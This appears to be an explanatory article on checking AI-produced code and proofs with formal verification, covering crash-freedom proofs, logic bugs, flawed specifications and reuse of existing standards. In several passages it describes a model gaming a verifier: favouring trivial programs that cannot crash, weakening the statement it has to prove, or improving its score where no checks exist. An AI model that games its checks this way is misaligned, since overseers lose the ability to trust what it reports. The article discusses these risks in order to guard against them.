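EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to 239 test programs running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs establish that these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that a library gives the right answer.

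A program that ignores its input and stops immediately can be proved never to crash. If a developer selected training examples only by such proofs, the training loop would favour short programs that do very little, just as any verifier applied repeatedly pulls a model toward the verifier's standard. The developer would also need to check that the programs do something useful.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with the faults that remain. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should work, such as letting a customer use the same voucher twice in a shop. Logic bugs don't cause crashes, so automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Machines can therefore detect some of these bugs too, at least when a model can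 infer the rule from the code and its purpose.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, identify two questions that a proof checker can't answer, one of which is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. In tests they cite, formal descriptions written by leading AI models were nearly 100% correct in form but matched the code's behaviour only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it largely reproduced a description from the original paper on the method. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The library proofs avoid much of this problem because they apply directly to the compiled instructions.

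The specification may also fail to express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A model that translated the claim into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI agent produced as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

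Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that specifications need experts, but their examples support it for now. A model rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof of the weaker statement.

### Specifications that already exist

People don't always have to write a new specification, however. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked the proof and a second program confirmed that the agents' statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. Because the library already contained the correct statement, nobody had to read the agents' version to make sure they hadn't proved an easier theorem.

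In a similar case from the library project, OpenNET reports that Claude was used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method for compressing data, follows the public standard RFC 1950. The people who wrote the standard published it in 1996 and had no part in the proof, but they had described what they wanted in enough detail for a machine to use it 30 years later.

Physical measurements can play the same role for claims about the world. If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature at 1,000 weather stations, a program can score all 1,000 forecasts against thermometer readings by the following evening. People chose where to put the stations and how to calibrate them, but nobody has to judge the forecasts. But if all the stations are on land, a training loop that selects forecasts by these readings could make the model's forecasts steadily worse over the ocean while its score improved.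 A program could detect the lack of stations at sea if somebody had thought to ask for coverage of the whole planet.

Human judgement is hardest to replace where no record exists of what a system is meant to do, or where the records conflict. Suppose a shop's documentation promises refunds that include delivery costs, but its code leaves them out. A model can find the contradiction, and a proof checker can check the code against either policy. Someone at the shop has to decide which policy was intended, but a program can then apply that decision to every later version of the code.
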